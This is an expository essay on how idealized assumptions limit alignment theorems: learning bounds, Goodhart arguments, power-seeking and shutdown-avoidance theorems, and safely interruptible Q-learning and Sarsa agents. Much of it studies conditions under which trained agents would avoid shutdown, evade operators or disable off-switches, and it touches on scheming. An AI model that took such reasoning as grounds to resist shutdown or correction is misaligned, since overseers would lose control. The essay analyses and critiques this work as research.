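# Modeling assumptions that separate alignment theorems from real trained systems

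## What a theorem's assumptions do

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what their developers and users intend. In some alignment research, researchers describe an agent or a learning program in a formal model, state some conditions, and prove what follows. Some theorems assume that an agent always chooses the best available action. Others assume unlimited data, neural networks of infinite width, or designers who have written down exactly the right objective. Trained systems usually break these conditions. An idealization is an assumption that researchers know to be false of real systems but make so that they can prove something.

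In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), Robert Solow wrote that all theory depends on assumptions "which are not quite true". He called an assumption crucial if the conclusions depend on it sensitively, and wanted crucial assumptions to be reasonably realistic. A similar term, decisive, is useful for alignment theorems. An assumption is decisive if removing it makes the conclusion false or unsupported, rather than only weakening it.

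A theorem has the form "if A, then B". When A is false of a system, the theorem gives no information about whether B holds for that system, and B may still hold for other reasons. Some people mistakenly apply B to a trained system as if A held, and others mistakenly reject B because A is plainly false.

### A robot in a corridor

A robot stands in a warehouse corridor. A delivery to the shelf one step to its left earns 1 point, a delivery to the shelf three steps to its right earns 2 points, and the task ends at either shelf. This is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The states are the robot's positions, the actions are a step left or right, and the rewards are the points. Every step succeeds, so the transition probabilities are all 0 or 1. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the action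 probabilities, in each situation. Comparing policies also requires a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step it lies in the future.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the near shelf is worth 0.9 at the start and the far shelf is worth 2 × 0.9³, or 1.458. The optimal policy, the one with the highest expected total reward in the model, therefore goes right. For a general discount factor γ, the far shelf wins when 2γ³ exceeds γ, which happens when γ is above about 0.71. This gives a small theorem that if every step succeeds, γ is above 0.71 and the robot follows an optimal policy, then it goes to the far shelf.

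Now suppose the robot's policy was learned in training, so the theorem no longer applies. The robot may still go right, since training may well find the better route, but it may go left if it reached the near shelf early in training and seldom tried anything else. We need facts about the training to know which it will do.

In a corridor this short, a learning program can store a separate value for every state and action. Such methods are called tabular. A robot that steers by camera encounters too many situations for a table, so its designers would use function approximation, in which shared parameters, such as those of a neural network, estimate values or actions for many states at once. The points are a proxy, a measurable objective used in place of the real goal, because the warehouse owner also cares whether the parcels arrive unbroken.

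Avoiding breakage involves a different kind of learning. Suppose the robot sorts fragile parcels from sturdy ones by photograph, and a learning program uses labelled examples to choose the sorting rule. Each candidate rule is a hypothesis, and the set of candidates is the hypothesis class. The usual theory assumes i.i.d. data, meaning that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. If the warehouse trains the robot on books and then switches to glassware, the result is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training or testing and those in use. The problem is realizable if the true rule is in the hypothesis class. A learner whose hypotheses or assumptions exclude the truth is misspecified, which causes distinct difficulties for learners that reason by Bayesian updating.

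### No change, a cost, or failure

Dropping an assumption can leave a conclusion unchanged, weaken it, or invalidate it. The corridor example shows all three when we drop the assumption that every step succeeds. Each attempted step now succeeds with probability p, and otherwise the wheels slip and the robot stays put. A step then takes a random number of attempts, so the average discount per completed step becomes pγ/(1 − (1 − p)γ).

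For γ = 0.9 and p = 0.9, the average discount is 0.890. The far shelf is now worth 1.41 and the near one 0.89, so the optimal route is unchanged, but its value has dropped by about 3%. With p = 0.25, the average discount is 0.692, the near shelf is worth 0.69 and the far shelf 0.66. An optimal robot now goes left, so the theorem's conclusion is false. The optimal route switches at p of roughly 0.27. The effect of violating an assumption therefore depends on the conclusion and on how badly the assumption fails. A conclusion is stable if it changes only a little when its assumptions are slightly violated. Here, the choice of route is stable until the slipping becomes severe.

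The textbook case of a measurable cost is realizability. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives short proofs of the bounds with and without it. Let the learner choose among |H| rules, and suppose that one of them is exactly right. The learner keeps any rule that makes no mistakes on the training examples. A bad rule, wrong on more than a fraction ε of parcels, gets through N independent examples without a mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is below e^(−εN). Adding this up over all the rules bounds the chance that any bad rule survives by |H|e^(−εN). Setting that chance to δ and solving for N gives

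N = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

For a million rules, an error of at most 0.01 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the bracketed sum is 13.8 + 3.0, so N is about 1,700.

Now drop the supposition that some rule is exactly right. The learner can no longer discard a rule for one mistake, because the best rule also makes mistakes. It has to estimate error rates and compare them, and an estimated rate fluctuates around the true one by an amount that shrinks only as 1/√N. The chosen rule may look slightly better than it is and the best rule slightly worse, so to end within ε of the best, every estimate has to be accurate to ε/2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, then gives a sufficient sample of

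N = (2/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ).

With the same numbers this is 20,000 × 17.5, or about 350,000. Giving up realizability has multiplied the sufficient sample by roughly 200.

Dropping realizability also changes the conclusion. Under realizability, the learner's error is at most 1%. In the general case, its error is within one percentage point of that of the best rule in the class, so if that rule is wrong on 30% of parcels, the guarantee is an error of at most 31%. The factor of 200 applies when realizability is replaced by no assumption at all. Bottou and Bousquet's *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* describes conditions on the data and the loss that give rates anywhere between the two, with realizability as an extreme case.

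Some theorems state assumptions that their proofs don't use. If a textbook proved either bound for photographs whose brightness follows a bell curve, a reader could drop that assumption, because neither proof uses the shape of the distribution. The product (1 − ε)^N does depend on independence, so 1,700 photographs of the same parcel would satisfy the formula's count but provide almost no evidence for its conclusion.

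If the class has infinitely many rules, ln|H| is infinite and both formulas are useless. Many infinite classes are still learnable, because learnability depends on how many different labellings the class can produce on a given sample. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this as the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines dividing a plane, it is 3. If the VC dimension is finite, it replaces ln|H|, apart from logarithmic factors, and the sample size again grows as 1/ε with realizability and 1/ε² without it. If it is infinite, no learner can guarantee success for every distribution and every true rule in the class. The number of parameters does not determine whether the VC dimension is finite. As Zhao points out, the rules that label a number x by the sign of sin(ax) have only one parameter, a, but their VC dimension is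 infinite.

NYU's *Intro & Supervised Learning Framework* (2026), a course lecture, gives an example of a learner that fails completely after training on three data points. The inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the correct label is always 1. The learner, free to choose any function, picks one that outputs 1 at the three inputs in its sample and 0 everywhere else. Its training error is zero and its true error is 100%. The data are i.i.d. and the true rule is among the candidates, so the two assumptions discussed above both hold. The missing assumption is a limit on which functions the learner may choose. If it may choose only constant functions, it learns the correct rule from the same three points.

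### Sufficient and necessary conditions

A sample of 350,000 photographs is sufficient, but 300,000 or even 3,000 might also be enough. Failing to meet a sufficient condition only removes one reason to expect success.

The standard example of a vacuous bound, one too loose to exclude anything, comes from deep learning. Zhao notes that, for the classifiers he analyses, the VC bound becomes informative only when the number of examples is at least on the order of the number of parameters. Many networks in use have far more parameters than examples, so the bound is vacuous for them. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) points out that, for some architectures in practical use, the classical trade-off suggests that learning should be impossible but does not prove it.

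Some assumptions are necessary for a theorem's conclusion. For yes-or-no classification, finite VC dimension is both necessary and sufficient for learnability in the classical sense, which requires success on every distribution. A network with a huge VC dimension can still do well on natural photographs without contradicting the theorem, because success on one distribution doesn't require success on all of them. An impossibility theorem therefore has to be read as carefully as a guarantee, to see exactly what it rules out.

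Results also differ in the kind of sufficient condition they give. The two sample-size formulas give a specific number of samples that is enough. An asymptotic guarantee applies in the limit of unlimited data, time or size, and if it comes without a rate of convergence, it provides no information about any particular training run.

### How far a trained model falls short

Many informal arguments about AI rest on one more idealization, that training produces a model which really does minimize the loss, or maximize the reward, that its developers specified. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, name this the Objective Satisfaction Assumption and argue that it fails in all realistic settings. They use a division of a model's shortfall that Bottou and Bousquet had set out earlier. The shortfall is the model's expected loss on the true distribution minus the lowest loss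 any function could reach, and it is the sum of the following:

- approximation error: the loss of the best function in the class, minus the lowest possible loss;
- estimation error: the loss of the function that fits the training data best, minus the loss of the best function in the class;
- optimization error: the loss of the model that training actually returned, minus the loss of the function that fits the training data best.

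Finite networks cannot represent everything, finite data represent the world imperfectly, and developers stop training before it converges. Maier and colleagues conclude that all three cause some error in practice and that a trained model "almost surely" misses its objective.

The paper makes a small, repairable mistake when it treats each of the three terms as nonnegative and concludes that any single nonzero term proves a shortfall. Optimization error measured on the true distribution can be negative, as Rosenberg's *Excess Risk Decomposition* (2018) and LMU's *Introduction to Machine Learning* both point out. A model that stops short of the best fit to its training data may do better on new data than the best-fitting model, and the negative optimization error can then exactly cancel a positive estimation error. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, keep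 optimization error nonnegative by measuring it on the training data, but their terms then add up to an upper bound on the shortfall, which can be positive even when the shortfall is zero. A positive approximation error does still prove a shortfall, because estimation and optimization error together cannot fall below zero.

Exact success is possible in principle. Suppose that one of the million sorting rules is right and every wrong one errs on more than 1% of parcels. Then, with 95% confidence, 1,700 photographs eliminate every wrong rule, and the shortfall is zero. In the corridor, value estimates that are off by 0.1 at every position still rank the moves correctly and so produce the optimal policy. The claim by Maier and colleagues is therefore an empirical generalization about large models on hard tasks, and it is very likely true.

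It is also very weak, because it denies an exact equality. A model that misses the lowest possible loss by one part in a billion violates the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, and so does a model that has learned nothing. The size of the shortfall is what matters for safety, and Rosenberg uses an artificial problem where it can be calculated. No classifier can get below 10% error on this problem. He fits decision trees, which classify by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, and varies their maximum depth.

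| Maximum depth | Training examples | Approximation error (points) | Estimation plus optimization error (points) | Error of the trained tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,024 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 17.6% |
| 4 | 1,024 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 14.4% |
| 6 | 1,024 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 14.8% |
| 8 | 1,024 | 0.2 | 6.1 | 16.2% |
| 8 | 8,192 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 12.1% |

Every tree in the table falls short of its objective, by nearly eight percentage points in the first row and about two in the last. Eight times as much data accounts for most of the improvement at depth 8. Some of the shortfall may be deliberate. Bottou and Bousquet observe that the training loss is only an approximation, so minimizing it with great accuracy is wasted effort. Stopping within a tolerance ρ of the minimum adds an error comparable to ρ. When computing time is the limit, the time saved can be used to process more examples, which may produce a better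 final model.

One could reply on behalf of Maier and colleagues that the three errors are averages, and an average can be small while the mistakes are serious. A sorting rule that is wrong on 0.1% of parcels mislabels a thousand in a million, and it matters whether those thousand are scattered at random or are all the lithium batteries. Maier and colleagues themselves argue from shortfall to danger using Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Drawing on results by other researchers, they consider the discrepancy between the proxy and the developer's true goal, and ask what happens as training selects ever more strongly for the proxy. Further optimization keeps helping if extreme values are more common in the goal than in the discrepancy, but if they are sufficiently more common in the discrepancy, it makes the outcome worse by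 the developer's own standard.

They acknowledge that the underlying proofs cover specific families of distributions and that nobody can check in advance which case applies to a real system. They call the harmful case a "plausible default" because human preferences leave many dimensions along which a discrepancy can grow. This judgement about extreme values is the decisive assumption in their argument for limiting optimization. Trained models miss their objective by some nonzero amount, but this is compatible with either case.

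## Optimal policies and trained policies

The optimal robot in the corridor goes to the far shelf because it earns points there. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what optimal policies do when the rewards are unknown. They proved that in many MDPs, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Later papers replaced optimality with weaker conditions to try to cover trained systems.

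### Power as average optimal value

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by how well an optimal agent does on average across many reward functions. Take a state s and draw a reward function R from some distribution D. An optimal policy that starts at s earns a total discounted reward V*(s). Subtract R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent has no control over where it already stands. Then average over D and rescale:

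POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

The factor in front keeps power finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state where the agent can stay or move to a neighbour and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

Power depends on D, the distribution over reward functions. If every reward function drawn from D rewards only the shutdown state, that state has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore look for comparisons that hold for most reward functions, and find them in environments with certain symmetries.

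Suppose an agent starts in a state with doors to a left room and a right room, each containing two places. In the right room it can stay in either place, but in the left room it can stay in only one and can only pass through the other. Everything the agent can do on the left therefore has a counterpart on the right. If a reward function makes going left strictly best, swapping the rewards of the left-hand places with those of their counterparts makes going right strictly best. Repeating the swap restores the original, so different reward functions always produce different swapped versions. Therefore, among all the ways of distributing a given set of rewards over the states, at least as many make going right strictly best as make going left strictly best.

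In the paper, "most reward functions" refers only to a count within orbits. The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions produced by permuting its rewards among the states. Most reward functions favour right if, in every orbit, at least as many strictly favour right as strictly favour left. An even split satisfies this definition, but the theorem also rules out the reverse claim, that most favour left, when the right side has a worthwhile option with no counterpart on the left. The count weights every permutation equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that designers may be more likely to specify some permutations than others. The result is therefore a proportion of each orbit, and it is a probability only if every reward function in the orbit is equally likely.

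The shutdown result concerns agents that maximize average reward per step over an endless run, the limiting case γ = 1. This average depends only on where the agent ends up. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, while a running agent can choose among many final states, so under most reward functions one of those states yields more reward than shutdown. Turner and colleagues also have results for discounted agents, but these require a closer match between two parts of the environment, a condition they describe as hard to satisfy.

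It is not true by definition that optimal policies seek power, as a small environment in the paper shows. Rewards are again random between 0 and 1. One action leads to a state with power 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3. The other leads to a state with power 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. Power is an average over goals, so a large gain under a few goals can outweigh small losses under many others.

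Turner and colleagues warn that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They expect the main conclusions to carry over to suboptimal policies, but leave the proof to later work.

### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, supplied a version that does not need optimality. Their example is the video game Pac-Man, with the player next to a ghost. Going left means immediate death, and going right leads eventually to a cherry or an apple. Give the three outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in every possible order:

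| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Death is best in two of the six cases and survival in four. With 99 kinds of fruit and a different utility for every outcome, death would be best in 1% of cases.

The player does not have to choose well for this to work. A player that always picks the outcome with the lowest utility also dies in two of the six cases, and one that picks at random survives with probability 2/3 in all six.

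Turner and Tadepalli call the common property retargetability. A decision rule takes a parameter θ, which might be a utility function or a training reward, and returns a probability for each outcome. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The rule is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for every θ that makes A more likely than B, n different permutations of θ each make B more likely than A. The problem must allow all the permuted parameters, and no two may be the same, even if they come from different θ. Every orbit therefore contains at least n times as many parameters that favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man example, A is death, B is the two fruits and n is 2.

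A rule that picks death whatever the utilities is not retargetable, because no rearrangement of θ changes its choice. The theorem therefore does not apply to it.

The effect of the parameter also depends on what it attaches rewards to. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player begins with five possible actions. Suppose that every action except climbing down is fatal. A rule that responds to rewards on actions will, for most settings of the parameter, pick one of the other four, and the player will die. A rule that responds to rewards on the final screen will usually pick climbing down, because a living player can reach far more final screens. Both rules are retargetable, but only the second tends to keep the player alive.

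Retargetability also depends on competence in the game Montezuma's Revenge. The deep Q-network (DQN), a reinforcement learning method from 2015, does not learn to leave the first room, no matter what values the designers give the game's items, so changing those values cannot retarget it to the rest of the level. A algorithm that can explore three more rooms can reach a sword as well as the key in the first room. It stays in the first room only if the key is worth more than the sword, so swapping their values makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms are generally more retargetable.

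When the decision-maker is a neural network, θ is the reward setting, and the decision rule is the whole training process together with the behaviour it produces. The theorem applies only if swapping the rewards of two outcomes in training also swaps which outcome the trained networks tend to bring about. Training has to reach both outcomes, because a reward the agent never encounters cannot affect what it learns, as Turner and Tadepalli note about the unexplored rooms. The swap must also occur despite the influence of the initial weights and any earlier training on text, and it must hold in the situation of interest, which may be unlike anything in training. Even then, the count can serve as a forecast only if developers are about as likely to choose one reward setting as its permutations.

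A language model's training can include simulated shutdowns, but developers will not let it include a successful seizure of real-world control. The reward assigned to that outcome therefore doesn't affect training, just as rewards in the rooms DQN never reaches don't. Turner and Tadepalli again speculate about a way around this. Capable agents may come to optimize goals represented inside the network, and different reward settings may instil different goals.

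### Reward and the learned goal

In his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", Turner disputed the inference from a system's training reward to its goal. In Turner and Tadepalli's summary, reward supplies gradients, the signals used to adjust a network's weights. These shape how the network generalizes, but they don't ensure that it will pursue reward outside training. In the corridor, a delivery to the near shelf strengthens whatever computation sent the robot left. The robot need not represent points at all, and if the owner changed the points after training, it would behave as before.

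The essay claims only that capable training methods do not necessarily produce reward optimizers, so some of them may. Turner later judged that the 2019 paper very strongly makes the mistake of treating reward as the agent's target, and that the retargetability paper makes it less strongly. He added disclaimers to the 2019 paper and came to consider optimal policies a misleading frame for alignment, though he still thinks the paper is good within its scope. These objections do not affect the proofs, which assume optimal policies.

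In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) accept that the learned goal may differ from the training reward. They define a training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function under which the trained agent's choice in each training state is optimal. For example, an agent trained on game levels that always end with a coin may have learned to value the coin or the end of the level.

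Suppose the trained agent enters a new state where one action shuts it down. Let r be the reward for the shutdown state, which pays once, and let c be the reward for a state the agent can revisit indefinitely. Let V be the expected number of visits to that second state, with later visits discounted. If shutting down is optimal, r is at least cV, so r is greater than c when V is greater than 1. If the two rewards are swapped, revisiting is worth at least rV and shutdown only c, so the agent no longer shuts down. Training visited neither state, so Krakovna and Kramar treat the swapped goal as equally compatible with training. With n such revisitable states, each compatible goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that avoid it. At least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals therefore avoid shutdown, which is half for n = 1 and 99% for n = 99.

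If the agent can reach a place in k steps and then stay there, V is γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ). The condition V > 1 then holds for any place within 22 steps when γ = 0.9, but only for places one step away when γ = 0.5.

The proof has two weak points. Exchanging rewards between unseen states keeps a goal compatible with training only if those states did not affect the agent's choices during training. If the agent could have gone to them and did not, a goal that puts a large reward there may no longer fit its behaviour. The proof also counts the shutdown reward only once, while in Turner and colleagues' model the agent receives it at every later step. With γ = 0.9, a shutdown state that gives a reward of 1 per step is worth about 9, and a resting place ten steps away that gives 0.9 per step is worth about 3. After the exchange they are worth about 8 and 3.5, so shutdown is still best and the exchange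 has not retargeted the agent.

### Six assumptions and a language-model agent

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions and call for research on how likely they are to hold. They ran no experiments, so applying the list to present systems takes judgement. An example is a language-model agent, which plans, calls software tools and reads the results. Halfway through a coding task, it receives a message telling it to stop, in a form that its training never included.

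The assumption of finitely many states and actions probably creates little gap between the theorems and real systems. The model picks from a fixed vocabulary and reads a limited length of text, so the number of possible inputs is very large but finite.

The size of the result depends on the discount factor γ. An agent that cares only about the current task behaves like one with a short horizon, so fewer places satisfy V > 1. If 99 suitable places lie within 22 steps and 4 of them are one step away, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the guaranteed share of shutdown-avoiding goals from 99% to 80%.

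The result depends on the assumption that rewards are never negative. Developers can penalize errors or wasted steps, and a learned goal might also include penalties for continuing. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for every further step and 1 point once for shutting down. Shutdown is then best, and swapping the rewards makes no difference because they are all equal. Adding a constant to make every reward positive does not avoid the problem, because it also rewards the agent for each extra step it keeps running.

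Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent cannot get from the new state to any state it visited in training. Whether this holds depends on what counts as a state. If a state is the condition of the files and programs, the agent can ignore the message and go back to the kind of editing it did in training, so the assumption probably fails. If a state is all the text the agent has read, every later state contains the message and is therefore new, so the assumption holds. But unless something deletes part of that text, it only grows, so no state recurs, n is 0, and the bound is vacuous. The theorem needs a description of the agent in which states recur and training states stay out of reach, which is hard to find for a coding agent.

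It is unclear whether such an agent learns a goal. Krakovna and Kramar define a goal as internal representations of favoured and disfavoured outcomes, which they treat as a reward function for simplicity. A language-model agent receives a new objective with each prompt. It may also have preferences that persist across prompts, such as a preference for finishing what it starts, but succeeding at many separate tasks does not show that it has them. Krakovna and Kramar's argument depends on the agent having learned a goal, because it counts the goals the agent could have learned.

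Finally, they assume that training picks the goal at random from the compatible set. This is almost certainly false, and the conclusion depends on it. Suppose 99 of 100 compatible goals avoid shutdown, but training is so biased towards following instructions that it produces the remaining goal nine times in ten. Counting goals would then predict shutdown avoidance 99% of the time, when the actual rate would be 10%. A bias towards finishing the task at any cost could equally make avoidance likelier than the count suggests. Counting arguments about scheming, in which a model behaves well in training to serve a hidden aim, also depend on how likely training is to produce each goal.

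### What the theorems would show if they applied

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad considers an argument for existential risk based on instrumental convergence, the idea that some subgoals help with so many final goals that many agents are likely to pursue them. The argument depends on a strong form of this idea, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It holds that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain values so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad notes that money is useful for many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it. He raises five challenges to the power-seeking theorems.

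One objection is premise shifting, because the theorems establish something weaker than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, such as a tendency to keep options open. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies will accumulate resources at others' expense, and say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents. A defender can answer that avoiding shutdown is itself worrying, because developers may rely on shutdown to stop a misbehaving agent. This supports concern about control, but Thorstad is right that the existential-risk argument needs a further step.

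His "wise fool" problem is that the models use tools from simple reinforcement learning to describe agents clever enough to defeat humanity, and those tools leave little room for reasons against doing so. This challenge is weaker because an MDP describes the choices an agent faces without limiting how it reasons about them, and the retargetability theorem covers any decision rule that responds to its parameter in the required way.

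The objection about designer neutrality is harder to answer. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the agent, but we want to know what will happen given the choices those people make. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that one without bad incentives may be hard to find. Krakovna and Kramar let training narrow the range of goals, but they then draw at random from the goals that remain, which again assumes almost nothing about the designers.

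Thorstad also objects that many of the theorems consider agents without much moral understanding or motivation, which he calls amorality, while existing models already reproduce many human moral judgements. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. The refusal is evidence that the model understands why the plan is wrong, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent would do in the middle of a long task. Thorstad also notes that an agent with bad goals may have reason to hide them.

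His remaining challenge is threat durability, the requirement that a threat have no easy fix. The 2026 paper illustrates it with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that replaces the single shutdown state. The agent can move between these states but never leave the network. By the symmetry argument, most reward functions now favour entering Dreamland. If this prediction is sound, developers have an easy fix. If it fails because a sensible agent would see all the dream states as much the same, then counting states was never a good guide to behaviour.

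The share of reward permutations in which shutdown is best depends heavily on how the modeller divides the world into states. With one shutdown state and nine other final states, all with different rewards, shutdown is best in 10% of permutations. If the modeller divides shutdown into 91 dream states, some dream state is best in 91%. The best reply is to attach rewards to features, as Turner and Tadepalli do when they value keys and swords and ignore other differences between screens. Dream states that differ only in the number of sheep then have the same reward, so adding more of them does not raise the share. But the modeller must now decide which features the agent's goal depends on, and that decision determines the share.

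The 2026 paper also argues that permutations are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has, so facts about permuted values matter only if it could easily have had those instead. Someone who would help an old lady across the street is not lucky to lack a value function that ranks robbing her above helping her, and adding blackmail and murder to that person's options does not make a crime more likely. However, some trained agents do acquire unintended goals close to the intended ones. Thorstad himself cites an agent that was trained to open chests with keys but went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. Such cases show that an agent can easily end up with the values of two things swapped if they occurred together in training, but they do not support giving equal weight to every permutation.

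### Convergence without a reward function

Other philosophers have asked which subgoals remain convergent when one assumes very little about an agent. According to Thorstad, J. Dmitri Gallow lists preserving options, preserving one's current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance, but not gaining power over others. Gallow argues that disempowering humans might even close off options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. He also warns that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, then power is useful by definition, which is uninteresting.

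Tarsney (2025) gives the most developed reply (*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*). He drops the MDP and its discounted rewards. His agent faces a finite decision tree and maximizes expected utility over the final outcomes. A random process generates the agent's utility function. The process must be symmetric, so that swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally probable utility function. It must also give every range of utility functions a positive probability, and it almost never produces an agent indifferent among all outcomes. Tarsney treats an agent's power as the set of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that it can bring about.

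If one option offers every lottery that another does and some more besides, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Tarsney admits that these results are elementary, but they imply that an agent in the second situation would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to gain the extra power. The results also apply to survival and free information, because a surviving agent can usually still do nothing and an informed agent can ignore what it has learned.

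Real choices usually involve giving something up, so one set of lotteries rarely contains another. Tarsney therefore also considers cases where one set contains the other only after the outcomes are relabelled, as in Turner and colleagues' symmetry argument. A random agent is then at least as likely to choose the larger set, but may be no more likely to. Suppose one branch gives outcomes X, Y and Z probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other branch offers two options, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and one with probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An agent that prefers X to Y takes the first branch, and an agent that prefers Y to X takes the second. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference, so it is equally likely to take either branch, even though the second has more options.

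Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents choose. With three outcomes, one option might let the agent eliminate an outcome, leaving the other two equally likely, while another lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 expects 1 from eliminating and 4/5 from raising. An agent that values only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 expects 1/2 from eliminating and 3/5 from raising. Which option gives more power therefore depends on how many of the outcomes the agent values.

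The ambiguity matters less near absolute power. Whatever its utilities, an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would do at least as well as it would in any other position, and near-certainty is almost as good. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. It may predict little about agents in a world of many competing powers, where seeking more power has drawbacks and risks.

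Tarsney's definition of power does not imply that one agent's gain is another's loss. If a group of friends ordering pizza would all accept any suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. When agents want different things and will not defer, power is probably at least partly rivalrous, but Tarsney leaves the proof for later. He also does not claim that the goals of actual AI agents resemble random draws. Like Turner and colleagues, he makes assumptions about agents' goals that treat all outcomes alike until evidence about training distinguishes them. There is a good deal of such evidence for a system trained to follow instructions.

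## Lookup tables and neural networks in reinforcement learning safety results

The power-seeking theorems describe agents after training, but other theorems describe the learning process, and many of those assume a tabular method. A well-known example concerns shutdown. An operator who repeatedly stops a robot changes the reward it earns, so a robot that learns from reward may learn to avoid the operator. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) proved that some learning algorithms do not have this problem.

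In the paper's example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it is raining when the robot goes out, so the operator shuts it down and brings it in, and it gets no reward. Trying to carry in a box therefore yields 0.5 on average, less than sorting, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors.

### Interruption as an override

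Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as something that temporarily replaces the agent's actions, not as an event in its environment. The agent has an ordinary policy π and an interruption policy, such as standing still. A function I(s) gives the probability that state s calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that the agent then complies. The agent therefore follows the interruption policy with probability θ·I(s) and follows π otherwise.

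θ has to start below 1, because an agent that always stops at some spot never learns what lies beyond it. It must then rise towards 1. One schedule that works at step t is θ = 1 − 1/log t, under which the agent ignores about 7% of interruptions at the millionth step and still 5% at the billionth. This would be a serious drawback in an emergency stop.

A learning agent is safely interruptible if, for every I and every interruption policy, some schedule of θ rising to 1 leaves π asymptotically optimal, meaning that if the interruptions stopped, π would in the limit earn as much as the best policy for the uninterrupted task. The agent can't refuse an override, unlike in the off-switch game, where it decides whether to accept shutdown. But it can still learn to avoid places where overrides happen, or to disable the switch beforehand, and the definition is meant to exclude this.

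### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step they move one entry a fraction α of the way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α × target.

If the step paid r and led to state s′, the targets are

- Q-learning: r + γ × the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′;
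- Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

In a version of the warehouse task that ends after one job and has γ = 0.9, sorting gives a reward of 0.6. Going outside gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state where carrying a box gives 1 and shutting down gives 0. An override counts as an action the robot took, so both algorithms correctly learn that carrying is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0.

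Q-learning and Sarsa assign different values to going outside. Q-learning's target is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 whether or not it rains, because it uses the best available action even when the operator forced a different one. Sarsa's target is 0.9 on dry trips and 0 on wet ones, an average of 0.45. Except when exploring, the Q-learning robot goes outside and the Sarsa robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong's variant, Safe Sarsa, draws a′ from π instead of from the interrupted behaviour, which makes the target 0.9.

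Because the Q-learning robot ignores the interruptions, it averages a reward of 0.45 per trip when it could have earned 0.6. Orseau and Armstrong also prove that a policy that is optimal given the interruptions is not safely interruptible in general. In their two-state example, the policy that is best without interruptions is worth 2. Once the agent complies at least half the time, that policy is worth less than 1.75, while avoiding the interruptions is worth 1.8. Safe interruptibility therefore requires a learner that does not maximize the reward it actually receives.

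### What the proof requires

The proof for Q-learning assumes that the reward function is correct and that the environment is an MDP. It also requires the following:

- There are finitely many states and actions, each pair has its own table entry, and the agent can reach every state from every other.
- Rewards are bounded.
- The learning rates for each entry add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.
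- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, despite the interruptions, while its policy π settles on the actions with the highest estimates.

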